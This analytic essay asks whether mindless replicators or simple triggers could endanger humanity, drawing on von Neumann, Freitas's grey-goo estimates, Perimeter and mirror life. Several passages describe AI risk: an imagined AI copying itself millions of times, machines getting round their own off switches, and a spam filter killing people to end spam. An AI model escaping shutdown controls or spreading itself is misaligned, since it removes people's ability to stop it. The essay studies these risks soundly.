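# Whether a machine needs intelligence to threaten human survival, and whether competitive selection decides who prevails

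## The two questions and the terms they use

The first question is whether a machine without intelligence could threaten human survival, and what intelligence would add to the threat. Discussions of whether machines could end human life, or push people aside, mostly focus on how intelligent the machines might become, but a machine might also do great harm because it multiplies or because nobody can stop it. The second question is about competition among agents. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm or a trading program. In a world with many artificial agents, they would compete with one another and with people for money, energy and computing power. The question is whether that competition determines who ends up in control and which agents have rights.

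A plan NASA once considered illustrates the question about intelligence. In 1979 a working group at the agency asked how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. The group estimated that ordinary machinery would need 6,000 years, while machinery that also built more machinery would need less than 20 (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). Suppose someone built a factory that expanded itself this way, but it followed fixed instructions and could not plan. Suppose someone also wrote a program that plans better than any person but runs on a single computer and cannot copy itself. Which is more dangerous, and why?

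One factory on the Moon harms nobody. Such factories would become dangerous in large numbers, and they stop multiplying when the ore runs out or when they meet an obstacle their designers did not foresee. The planner could foresee obstacles and look for ways round them, but it depends on others to carry out its plans and can be stopped by switching off its computer. The comparison gets harder when one ability can substitute for the other. A capable planner could persuade or pay someone to copy it, and ten million factories may get past an obstacle because a few of them happen to be on the far side of it. People disagree mostly about how far this substitution goes, and their disagreement is hard to follow without separate terms for the two abilities.

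### The basic terms

Intelligence has no agreed definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gathers some 70, many of which strongly resemble each other. The usual human tests are not much help with machines. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that an IQ score only ranks a person against other people, and that feats of memory and arithmetic that once seemed a hallmark of the human mind are trivial for a computer. Legg and Hutter wanted a concept that would fit people, dogs, flies and robots alike. In that spirit, intelligence can be defined as the ability to reach goals in varied and new situations by modelling the world and choosing actions accordingly. A driver who meets a closed road uses this ability to recall the layout of the town and work out a detour. A thermostat also reaches a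 goal, but only one, and it cannot try another method, such as opening a window, if the boiler won't turn off.

Something is robust if it can keep working and spreading despite damage, changed conditions and attempts to stop it. A dandelion is robust because it grows back from the root when its top is cut off, and its seeds drift into the next garden.

A replicator is anything that causes copies of itself to be made, whether a molecule, a program or a machine. A chain letter is a replicator because it contains a request to send it on, and people comply. The biologist Richard Dawkins, who brought the term into evolutionary theory, defined it more loosely, as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he gave replicators three basic properties: the type lasts a long time, it yields many copies,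 and the copies are accurate. The encyclopedia also stresses that genes copy themselves only with the help of complicated molecular machinery, much as a page needs a photocopier. A replicator can therefore be very simple if it has complex surroundings to help copy it.

Selection is the change in a population that occurs when variants pass on their traits and multiply at different rates. Suppose that some dandelions in a lawn flower close to the ground and that their seedlings do the same. The mower cuts the heads off the tall ones before they seed, so after some years most of the dandelions are short, even though nobody wanted short dandelions.

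Fitness is the expected number of copies a variant leaves in a given environment. A short dandelion is fitter than a tall one in a mown lawn, but the tall one would probably do better in an uncut meadow, where grass would shade the short one. High fitness doesn't imply worth or intelligence. Legg and Hutter joke that if tests of animal intelligence measured success by survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

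Control is the power to decide what a system does, to change it and to stop it. Someone can have one of these powers without the others. A railway passenger can stop a train by pulling the emergency brake but cannot choose its destination, and a mechanic can rebuild the engine without having any say in the timetable.

### What counts as a machine

The word "machine" may mean a device (such as the lunar factory), a program (such as a computer virus) or a system of organisations (such as the mines, power stations, ports and firms that together produce cars). The English writer Samuel Butler used the last sense in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, describes how Butler compared a complicated machine to "a city or society" and asked how few machines had not been produced by other machines. On this view, no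 single machine has to build a whole copy of itself, just as no single ant in a colony has to.

How easily a machine spreads, and whether people can stop it, depends on which sense of "machine" is meant. A device needs ore, energy and time for every copy, and people can find it and break it. A program copies itself in seconds using almost no resources, but it needs computers that belong to someone, and getting rid of it means reaching every copy. A system of organisations has no off switch. It also includes people, so it contains a great deal of human intelligence even when none of them intends the overall result. The question "Could a machine without intelligence endanger everyone?" may therefore have a different answer in each case, and evidence about computer viruses does not apply to factories without further argument.

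### Three meanings of "competition decides"

Someone who says that competition decides who prevails may mean that competition causes the outcome, because the winners hold their place by having outgrown or outbid the rest. They may instead mean that an observer can predict the outcome by examining the competitors beforehand. Some people mean that competition justifies the outcome, so that the winners are entitled to what they hold.

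The philosopher Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864. If "the fittest" simply means those that left the most copies, the phrase means only that those who prevail prevail, and nobody can use it to predict anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes the reply that most philosophers of biology favour, which treats fitness as a tendency, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and an organism can be fit and still, by bad luck, leave no offspring. Under this definition the theory is no longer empty, but the fitter competitor wins only with some probability, so fitness can be a cause of success without predicting it with certainty.

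Even the probability is hard to determine. The encyclopedia gives an example in which one type leaves two offspring every year, while another leaves one and three in alternate years. Both average two, but the average alone doesn't predict how much each type grows. Over ten generations, the steady type multiplies by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, and the fluctuating type by 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243 (the entry prints 512 for the steady type, which is only nine doublings). Variation is one complication among many, because rivals develop counter-strategies to each strategy for leaving more offspring, and the list of things to measure has no obvious end. Competition can thus cause an outcome that no one could have foreseen. Some philosophers separate causing from predicting in the opposite way, and argue that the fitness of a trait is a statistic for forecasting evolutionary change and does not cause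 it.

Justifying an outcome is a further step beyond explaining or predicting it. Thomas Henry Huxley, the Victorian biologist who was Darwin's best-known defender, attacked that step in his essay *Evolution and Ethics*. He observed that "fittest" has a connotation of "best", and that "best" has a moral flavour. His counter-example, retold in Philosophy Now's *Nature Red in Tooth and Claw*, was a sudden cooling of the climate, after which selection would fill the land with ever more stunted and humble plants. Competition in the cold would fully explain why those plants were there and the others were gone, and an observer who knew the cooling was coming could have predicted it. Nobody would conclude that the change was an improvement, or that the vanished trees had deserved to go. *Jungle versus Garden* quotes a letter of October 1890, some years before the essay, in which Huxley had already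 complained about the word. He wrote that natural selection "may work towards degradation", and pointed to parasites that live on the skin of other animals.

The cooling example shows that competition can cause an outcome that has no justification, but not that competition never justifies anything. People think the winner of a fair race deserves the prize, but they think so because the race has rules and the runners agreed to them. Neither was true of the trees in the cold.

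### Butler's letter and von Neumann's machine

Both questions are older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". The writer was Butler, then a sheep farmer in the province who had recently read *On the Origin of Species*. He traced one line of descent from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, and another from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century to the pocket watch. He proposed that machines formed a new kingdom beside the animals and plants, and that usefulness to people had shaped them as natural selection shapes living things. He argued that machines were improving far faster than any animal, so people were making their own successors and would in time be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people.

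Butler wrote in the letter that people were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to them what intellect had been to the human race. He already had a substitute for intelligence in view, and he did not say that the machines would need to think. He also wrote that their reproduction "will remain always in our hands", and gave this as a reason to expect kind treatment, since machines that depend on people benefit from keeping them. A page later he conceded that machines might one day acquire reproductive organs of their own, because people were working to that end. He advised destroying every machine at once.

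Commentators still dispute whether Butler meant to support Darwin or mock him, and he did not hold the position for long. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that by 1865 he was describing machines as extra limbs of the human body rather than as a rival species. Others took the idea further. In a talk of about 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall imagined a machine that made others like itself, with small accidental differences, so that those best at finding fuel would last longest. The narrator of George Eliot's last book (1879) foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves and that replace humanity without being conscious.

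None of these writers could say whether a machine could build a copy of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann took up that problem in the 1940s. In *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, Burks (1969), who edited von Neumann's unfinished manuscript, treats it as a question about logical organisation. He asks what arrangement of parts is enough for an automaton, a machine that runs by fixed rules, to reproduce itself. He has the reader picture an endless lake with parts such as switches, girders, sensors, mechanical hands, and cutting and welding tools drifting on its surface. A machine floats among them and assembles its copy from whatever comes within reach.

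There seems to be an obstacle. A machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, together with the equipment for reading that description, so one would expect the product to be simpler than the builder. And a machine that contained a description of itself would apparently need a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* gets round this with four components:

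- a builder, A, which constructs whatever machine an instruction describes;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any instruction without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which has A build the new machine, has B copy the instruction, places the copy inside the new machine and releases it;
- an instruction, I<sub>D</sub>, which describes the machine D = A + B + C.

Inserting I<sub>D</sub> into D produces a machine called E. When E runs, A reads the instruction and builds a second D. B then copies the instruction, and C puts the copy into the second D, which makes it a second E. This avoids the regress because the machine both carries out the instruction and copies it. The definition isn't circular, since D is complete before anyone writes I<sub>D</sub>. The instruction can also describe an extra device, F, which E will build alongside its copy. An accidental change in the F part of the instruction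 passes to the offspring and leaves their ability to reproduce intact, so machines of this kind could evolve.

Von Neumann worked out the design in detail only for an idealised grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. By an early estimate, one machine with its instruction tape would take up about 200,000 cells, and no computer of his time could have run it. Pesavento presented the first working version, somewhat simplified, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* in 1995.

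Von Neumann's design shows that copying does not require intelligence, at least where the surroundings supply finished parts, because nothing in A, B or C models the world or weighs one action against another. The need for finished parts is a demanding condition. The NASA engineers who returned to the problem in 1980 wanted a factory that worked from lunar soil, but even they proposed to begin with a robot that assembled ready-made modules, and NASA never funded the work. Von Neumann's machine is a replicator, but it has hardly any robustness. *From Idea to Reality* notes that the design leaves out fuel and energy and has no means of repairing itself, so any outside damage would threaten it.

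### Two standard positions

Most writers on AI risk start from the view that extreme intelligence is what makes a machine dangerous. The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* argues that this is the one trait worth worrying about, and that the Terminator, the armoured and nearly indestructible robot of the films, lacks it. Strength and indestructibility, it says, are the wrong things to fear. It supports this by comparing people with chimpanzees. Human brains are not much bigger, yet there are billions of people and only hundreds of thousands of chimpanzees, and many other species now survive only if people decide to preserve them. A machine that outstripped people in the same way might dominate them in the same way, even if its goals were not hostile. A spam filter with enough intelligence and power might find that the surest way to end spam is to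 kill everyone who could send it.

The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on a single case, in which intelligence arrived together with hands, language and large groups. In the same article's story, the imagined AI makes millions of copies of itself, and much of what it accomplishes depends on them. A defender can answer that developers are trying hard to increase intelligence, while hardly anyone is trying to build a machine that multiplies as fast as possible. That is a reason to expect danger from intelligence sooner than from rapid copying, but it leaves open whether a machine could threaten human survival without intelligence.

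The standard position on competition is that the fittest agents will prevail and that they should. Huxley discussed it as the "ethics of evolution", the belief that because plants and animals had advanced through the struggle for existence, human society must rely on the same struggle to improve. Applied to artificial agents, it holds that whichever systems spread furthest and gather the most resources will end up in charge, and that their success entitles them to be. A person can accept the forecast without the moral claim, or the moral claim without the forecast. In 1863, for example, Butler was certain that the machines would win but wanted them all destroyed.

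## How a machine without intelligence could endanger everyone

Two kinds of machine might threaten everyone even though they cannot plan. One would copy itself until it had used up or smothered the living things that people depend on. The other would be a simple trigger connected to weapons powerful enough to kill everyone. The Soviet Union built something close to such a trigger.

### A simple trigger joined to great destructive power

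Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the pure form of such a trigger in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device, buried deep underground, whose only function was to destroy all human life. A computer connected to hundreds of sensors across the United States would set it off if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. The computer would only have to count explosions, which requires no intelligence.

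Kahn's Doomsday Machine was a thought experiment about deterrence. The machine would frighten an enemy, who could not disable it with a surprise attack or hope that its owners would lose their nerve. Kahn still rejected it because nobody could control it once it was running. If deterrence failed even once, through an accident or a miscalculation, the machine would kill everyone, including its owners.

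The Soviet counterpart was Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee a nuclear counter-attack even if a first strike killed the leadership. The American analyst Bruce Blair made it public in 1993, and Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems, later described how it operated. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Its main components are command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. In flight they would broadcast launch orders to the missiles below, which could then fire even if ordinary communication lines had failed. The Soviet military tested the system in November 1984 and put it into service early in 1985.

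It is less certain how much of this would happen without people. In Yarynich's account, the leadership has to switch the system on during a crisis. The system then checks whether sensors have detected nuclear explosions on home soil and whether the links to the General Staff are dead. If both are true, the authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker, who decide whether to use it. The journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners considered and rejected a version without the officers. Some former officials have described the system as more automatic than Yarynich does, and outsiders cannot check its present settings.

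An incident in September 1983 shows why the officers matter. A Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm, but a device wired to fire on that warning would have fired.

Even a fully automatic Perimeter would not have been Kahn's machine, because it would have started an ordinary nuclear war, which might leave survivors. Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could ruin enough harvests to starve more than five billion people, most but not all of humanity. But the harm a trigger does depends on the weapons it sets off, and more destructive weapons would not need a more intelligent trigger.

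People have to supply all of a doomsday device's destructive power in advance, which takes years of work, a large budget and many willing staff. A replicator could start as a single small object and build up its destructive power by itself.

### What a runaway replicator would need

The best-known warning about runaway replicators came from the engineer Eric Drexler in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed bacteria-sized machines that would build things molecule by molecule, and realised that such a machine might also copy itself. He warned that tough artificial "bacteria", able to eat almost anything, could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a simple laboratory accident might be enough to start this scenario, which became known as grey goo. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy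 Recommendations*, quotes the warning and makes the first systematic attempt to calculate how fast the process could go. He calls the conversion of the biosphere into replicators "global ecophagy".

To be dangerous on this scale, a replicator must multiply quickly, use a wide range of materials and resist removal. Resisting removal matters because a population grows only while its reproduction number, R, is above 1. R is the average number of new working copies that each copy produces before something removes it. If a machine makes one copy a day and lasts ten days, its R is 10 and the population grows rapidly. If clean-up crews destroy each machine after half a day on average, R falls to 0.5 and the population dies out, even though the machines copy themselves as fast as before.

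A narrow diet would also limit the damage. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk might come from a replicator that eats one uniform material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in roads, and spreads with traffic. It could wreck the world's transport, but it would starve once it had eaten the roads and tyres. The asphalt in the world's roads weighs only about 0.6% as much as all living things on Earth. To threaten everyone directly, the replicator would have to digest wood, leaves, microbes and flesh, and keep working in frost, heat and salt water.

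Freitas and Merkle quote a list of the equipment this would take from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research and advocacy group. A single, very small machine would need a means of moving, a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light, a full set of blueprints with a computer to read them, a metabolism that breaks down whatever it finds, and tools to turn the results into new machines. None of this requires intelligence. Bacteria do all five things in their own way without a brain, although no bacterium can eat everything.

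### The arithmetic of growth

Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, according to a census that Bar-On, Phillips and Milo published in 2018. Suppose a replicator population starts with one gram of carbon and doubles at regular intervals. To contain as much carbon as all living things, it must reach 5.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> grams, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(5.5 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 58.9, or 59 whole doublings. At one doubling a minute, this takes about an hour, and at one a day, about two months. Freitas used a figure twice as large, 1,100 billion tonnes, which adds only one doubling.

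Freitas began with a single machine instead of a gram. He estimated that the smallest workable design would contain about 70 million atoms, roughly the size of the simplest living cell, and that it might copy itself in 100 seconds. If every finished part goes to work at once, a starting mass M<sub>0</sub> grows to M<sub>0</sub>e<sup>t/τ</sup> after time t, where τ is the copying time. With unlimited food everywhere, the machine's descendants would convert the biosphere in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. If a machine starts work only when it is complete, the mass is M<sub>0</sub>2<sup>t/τ</sup>, and the same growth takes about three hours.

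Exponential growth is hard to notice until late. Ten doublings before they use up the available carbon, the replicators have taken less than a thousandth of it. If they double once a day, they take the rest in ten days.

But the same arithmetic gives an absurd result for bacteria. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, and the fastest kinds divide every 15 to 20 minutes. At 20 minutes per division, the descendants of one cell would outweigh all the carbon in living things after 99 doublings, or 33 hours. Bacteria have existed for more than three billion years without this happening.

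### Why real growth falls short

A population of replicators can keep doubling only if every copy has food within reach. On the ground, a replicator's descendants soon surround it, and only those at the edge of the patch still have food. The patch then spreads at a steady speed, like mould on bread, so its area grows with the square of the time. If the edge advances ten metres a day, the patch covers about one square kilometre after 59 days.

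Wind could carry the machines further. Freitas assumed an average wind speed of ten metres a second and found that replicators from one release point would need about 23 days to reach the far side of the Earth. With a million release points some 20 kilometres apart, the time falls to around 40 minutes, so distance alone does not rule out a fast catastrophe. However, somebody would have to organise the million releases, because a mindless machine could not.

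The need for energy would keep the replicators near the surface. The natural radioactivity of ordinary rock supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while designs for such machines typically need at least 100,000. Living matter is a far better fuel. A square metre of land holds about ten kilograms of it, whose chemical energy equals at least ten days of cloudless sunshine.

Scarce elements slow the copying. In the designs Freitas examined, sulphur was the worst case. Living things and rocks contain so little of it that collecting enough could make copying up to 41 times slower, which would turn 100 seconds into more than an hour. Plankton in the open ocean have the same difficulty with iron. A better design might need less sulphur, so the shortage would probably delay the copying rather than prevent it.

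Waste heat sets a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicator would release about 100 million joules. The Earth's living things weigh roughly 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> kilograms, so converting them all would release about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. If that happened within two hours, the heat would be several hundred times the sunlight reaching the Earth, and the forests would burn before the replicators could consume them. Spread over 20 months, it would be about 10<sup>16</sup> watts, or 6% of the sunlight. A planet's temperature, measured from absolute zero, rises with the fourth root of the power it radiates, so an extra 6% of power raises the temperature by about 1.4%, or 4°C. Freitas took this to be roughly the warming that climate monitoring would detect immediately, so he gives 20 months as the time for a complete conversion near the threshold of detection.

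If the average temperature is to stay below about 27°C, the replicators also reach the heat limit early, after converting only 0.001% of living matter. From then on, the planet can shed only a fixed amount of extra heat each second, so the replicators can add only a fixed mass each second, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas calculated that the last 17 doublings would take about seven months. With unchecked growth, they would take half an hour.

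This limit depends on engineering, because a more efficient machine would waste less heat. Drexler had estimated that the waste could in theory be a thousand times smaller. Freitas found that the final doubling could then take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water or burning the food, but he knew of no design that efficient. Plants, after evolving for a very long time, still use 38 million joules to fix a kilogram of carbon.

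Very slow replicators would have the opposite problem, because plants grow back. Freitas estimated that replicators would have to remove at least 0.4%, and perhaps as much as 10%, of all living matter every year to outpace regrowth. The process could still finish at a wide range of speeds between that minimum and the heat limit. Because of these physical limits, it would take months or years rather than hours, and people would survive only if they noticed in time and could do something about it.

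### Detecting replicators and stopping them

Freitas considered several kinds of replicator and concluded that people could detect all of them early if they were looking. The warning time varies greatly between kinds.

| What the replicators live on | Speed | First sign |
|---|---|---|
| Living things | About 20 months, with 4°C of warming | Heat visible to satellites |
| Air and sunlight | About two days to block out the sun | Sunlight 1% dimmer, 3.5 hours before full darkness |
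| Rock and sunlight | About 2.6 years to equal the mass of living things | Machines in soil samples |
| Methane and dissolved carbon in the sea | No estimate | Water near the seabed 1°C warmer, at about 20,000 tonnes of replicators |

Freitas's conclusion is weakest for airborne replicators, particles about half a micrometre across that would build copies of themselves from the gases in the air. A warning of 3.5 hours is too short to organise any response. Freitas suggested that better versions of the dust counters in microchip factories might detect the particles at a hundred-millionth of their final mass, but at his growth rate that would still give only about 14 hours. His proposed defence, in which machines that cannot copy themselves drag fine nets through the air, would take 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once. The defenders might still catch up, because once the particles had blocked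 out the sun, they would have no spare light for faster growth and would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

All of this assumes that the nets are already in place around the world. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had argued for abandoning the research, called such a worldwide shield "outlandishly dangerous" and could not imagine anyone deploying it. Freitas and Merkle answer that a ban would fail and would mostly hold back the people working on defences.

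A replicator designed as a weapon would be harder to defend against. Freitas described a population that first multiplies as quietly as possible, then stops copying itself and begins to destroy. It would combine runaway replication with a doomsday trigger, since the machines would build their own arsenal and a simple signal or a count could set it off. He argued that defenders have the advantage in the first phase, when the machines must both copy themselves and hide, but lose most of it in the second.

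The NASA engineers who worked on a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980 were among the first to consider the danger of such machines without assuming that they were intelligent. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), which published their results, states that self-replicating systems might become a threat "independent of their intelligence". The engineers planned to land a 100-ton "seed" factory that would mine the soil, make its own parts and build more factories. One copy would take 100 to 1,000 years if the factory had to produce all 84 elements that industry commonly uses, so they tried to do without the rare ones. They also considered how to build a limit into the replicator, which would be easier than hunting down a population without one.

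They proposed two controls for the factories. The building instructions could contain a counter that stops replication after a set number of generations, and people on Earth could cut the power by radio. Cutting the power would work because a factory generates its power in one place and distributes it, whereas each cell in an animal produces its own. The team was more worried about machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tonnes. Once there were many of these, people might find it almost physically impossible to control them. One remedy would be predator machines that take the others apart, though the predators would also need careful control. Even a slowly growing supply of predators could hold down an exponentially growing population, as long as destroying a machine is much quicker than building one.

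The NASA team also asked what a machine would need to bypass its own off switch. It would have to form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and, if the switch was a physical part, rebuild itself. The team thought that a machine lacking any of these abilities probably could not work out how to prevent its shutdown. It could still lose the switch by accident. If a copying error deleted the generation counter, the altered machine and its descendants would go on multiplying after the others had stopped.

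Another design, which Freitas and Merkle call the broadcast architecture, avoids this failure. The machines carry no blueprints and build only from instructions sent by a transmitter, so turning it off stops copying everywhere. But the machines are useless wherever the signal does not reach.

By 2004 Drexler had concluded that there was no good reason to build free-living replicators. His early proposals had copied biology, with swarms of small machines that each carried everything needed to reproduce. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, whose abstract appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that a factory with tiny robot arms fixed in place would be simpler and more efficient. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) explains that an arm removed from such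 a factory would do nothing, like a light bulb out of its socket, and that the factory could not move about and would need purified raw materials to work.

This largely answers Drexler's fear of an accident, since a laboratory that never builds a free-living replicator cannot let one escape. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that physics allows such a machine and called for a ban, but they thought that building one would be very difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. They considered an arms race in ordinary weapons made in the new factories the more serious danger. Freitas and Merkle reply that somebody may still build an inefficient and unnecessary machine. Phoenix's own organisation named irresponsible hobbyists as one possible source, since people already release large numbers of computer viruses and worms.

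### Whether mindless replicators exterminate

The philosopher Maarten Boudry offers a biological reason to expect survivors if a replicator did escape. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay about AI programs that might copy themselves outside human control, he argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. He expects the same of self-copying programs, which would face defenders who keep adapting to them.

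The usual explanation is that a parasite's R falls as it kills its hosts. Suppose each animal infected with a fatal disease passes it to three others when the population is at full size, and meets fewer animals as the population falls. When two thirds are gone, each case leads to only one more. The epidemic may continue a little past that point, but then it shrinks and some animals survive. Boudry mentions one exception in a footnote, where he says early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He attributes this to human intelligence and technology, so it seems to support the view that a mindless replicator would stop before causing extinction.

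The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* is a counter-example. It infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians, which absorb salts through their skin. Badly infected animals lose so much salt from their blood that their hearts stop. The spores swim through water, and the trade in live amphibians has carried the fungus around the world. In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Scheele and colleagues linked it to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of which they presumed extinct. Lambert and colleagues objected in 2020 that the data behind the total were deficient and that nobody knows the true number. Individual collapses are much better documented. Karen Lips and her colleagues were already monitoring amphibians at El Copé in Panama when the fungus arrived in 2004, and they recorded mass deaths across many species within months.

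The fungus can do this because it has many hosts, some of which tolerate it. American bullfrogs, for example, often carry it without becoming ill. Biologists call such a species a reservoir host because it maintains the infection and passes it to others. When the vulnerable frogs in a pond become rare, the bullfrogs keep releasing spores, so the risk to each remaining vulnerable frog hardly falls.

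Suppose a vulnerable population starts with 1,000 frogs, half of them die each year from a fungus caught from bullfrogs, and breeding increases the survivors by a fifth. The population is then multiplied by 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 each year, and after 14 years less than one frog is left on average. If the fungus had depended on these frogs alone, the death rate would have dropped along with their numbers.

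The evidence about parasites is also biased. A parasite that kills off its only host dies out too, so the parasites biologists can study today are mostly ones whose hosts survived. They are therefore weak evidence about a new replicator, especially one that could live without its victims.

Boudry's argument is strongest for the case he had in mind, a program that copies itself. Such a program needs working computers, and for now it needs people to supply them with power and spare parts, so killing everyone would also end its spread. Drexler's artificial bacteria would live on plants, soil and sunlight, so they could keep multiplying after every human had died. A doomsday device only has to work once, so it needs no host.

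The frog extinctions are still an imperfect guide to human extinction, because some of the lost species lived in only a few mountain streams, whereas people live on every continent. People can also work out what is killing them, filter their air and water, and keep away from one another. A replicator would have to overcome these defenses, and it might not reach everyone even if it spread to most places.

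In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the *Science* article *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* about a replicator that might be unusually hard to resist, a bacterium built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made one, and the group thought that doing so was probably at least a decade away. A mirror bacterium would be no more intelligent than an ordinary one, but they feared that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise it, and that the natural enemies of ordinary bacteria might leave it alone. It could then spread through many ecosystems and infect a wide range of hosts. The group, which included researchers who had once hoped to create mirror life, recommended that nobody do so without strong evidence that it would be safe.

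## What intelligence adds to the threat, and what can replace it

A machine with no intelligence of its own may still depend on the intelligence of the people who design, supply or carry it. Making a mirror bacterium, for example, would take chemists years of planning, though the bacterium itself would plan nothing. Breaking a threat into tasks can help show where it needs intelligence. Anything that endangers everyone must get materials and energy, reach people wherever they live, survive attempts to stop it, and keep working without human upkeep for as long as the killing takes.

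### The four tasks

A system that can plan may get resources in ways its makers never considered. If it runs out of copper, it can look for another ore, redesign the part in aluminium or buy more copper. A system that cannot plan must live on something that rarely runs out, as grass lives on light, air and water, or it needs people to supply it. People sometimes supply very simple systems on a huge scale. Bitcoin, a digital currency, is a set of fixed rules that let people earn new coins by running the computers that keep its records. The rules contain no model of the world, yet the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in 2025 that the computers used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly half a per cent of the world's total. People supply such a system only while they benefit, so they would soon stop supplying a machine that was visibly killing them.

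Intelligence also helps in reaching people who live in different places and protect themselves in different ways. A planner could work out that a submarine crew must eventually come ashore for food. A simpler system can spread in all directions, as pollen does, or travel with people, as influenza does. It does not need to find anyone if it changes something everyone depends on. Freitas's airborne replicators, for example, would darken an unmapped village as much as a capital city. Cooperation can also substitute for intelligence. *Robot Evolution*, which considers robots that could reproduce and evolve, argues that machines no more intelligent than animals might do serious harm, and that their numbers and teamwork could be decisive, as they are for ants and wasps.

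Intelligence probably helps most in surviving countermeasures, because a planner can prepare for a defence before anyone uses it. Evolution responds only to defences that already exist, but a large population partly makes up for this. Suppose a poison kills every copy of a replicator except the one in a billion that carries a protective mutation. In a population of a trillion, about 1,000 copies survive, and their descendants are all resistant. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. If people use two poisons at once, and surviving each requires a different one-in-a-billion mutation, only one copy in 10<sup>18</sup> has both. The expected number of survivors in the same population is one-millionth, so the population almost certainly dies out. Doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once for the same reason.

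The combined treatment works only if both poisons reach every copy, since a copy exposed to one poison at a time can adapt in two easy steps. Reaching every copy is hard. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry points out that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox.

Designers can also build their own foresight into a machine. A typical computer virus uses an attack that its author wrote after finding a weakness, so the virus does not search for weaknesses itself. The attack works on every computer with that weakness until somebody repairs it.

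Upkeep is the need that varies most between kinds of machine. A weapon that finishes its work in an hour needs maintenance only beforehand, and bacteria repair themselves with whatever is around them. Software is the hardest to keep running, because its computers need chips from a long chain of specialised factories, and the backup generators at a data centre usually hold fuel for a few days at most. A program that killed the people who run the power stations would soon stop too, unless other machines could already do their work. But the program, like Kahn's Doomsday Machine, might not have to outlast its victims, so *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* goes too far in concluding that computers cannot threaten human existence unless they can reproduce completely without human help.

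### Whether simple machines are worth worrying about

In 2019 the machine-learning researcher David Krueger wrote a post on the forum LessWrong about "convergent rationality", the idea that capable AI systems tend to become more rational as they learn, even if they start with serious limitations. In the comments, he claimed that a system could threaten human survival without being very rational, if it were a very powerful replicator or a very powerful optimiser, meaning a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some measure.

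Another researcher asked in what sense a powerful optimiser was not rational, and why anyone should expect grey goo. Krueger answered that intelligence is only one of the traits that let one form of life outcompete another. He thought the realistic danger was an AI that had significant flaws but excelled at a few strategically important skills and thought much faster than people. The researcher replied that many things could in theory outcompete humanity, but that this changes nobody's plans unless one of them is likely to exist. The researcher compared the worry to the possibility that aliens once buried a weapon that will explode tomorrow, and contrasted it with intelligent machines, which developers are at least trying to build.

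Krueger answered that companies also try to make systems as competitive as possible at narrow, profitable tasks, whether or not this makes them generally intelligent. Krueger added that AI systems acting freely in the world might create replicators by accident, or because nothing in their goals discouraged it, and that people might not notice in time.

Experiments give some support to the idea that replicators can arise by accident. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a simulated "soup" with short random programs that could overwrite one another. Nobody had written a replicator, but in many runs programs that copied themselves appeared and took over. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to replicators that also develop other functions. The 2024 soup was unusually favourable to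 replicators, however, because its programming language contained instructions for copying data and any program could overwrite its neighbour, which ordinary computers are built to prevent. The experiments show that replicators can arise without a designer under favourable conditions, but they give little evidence of how often this would happen on a real network.

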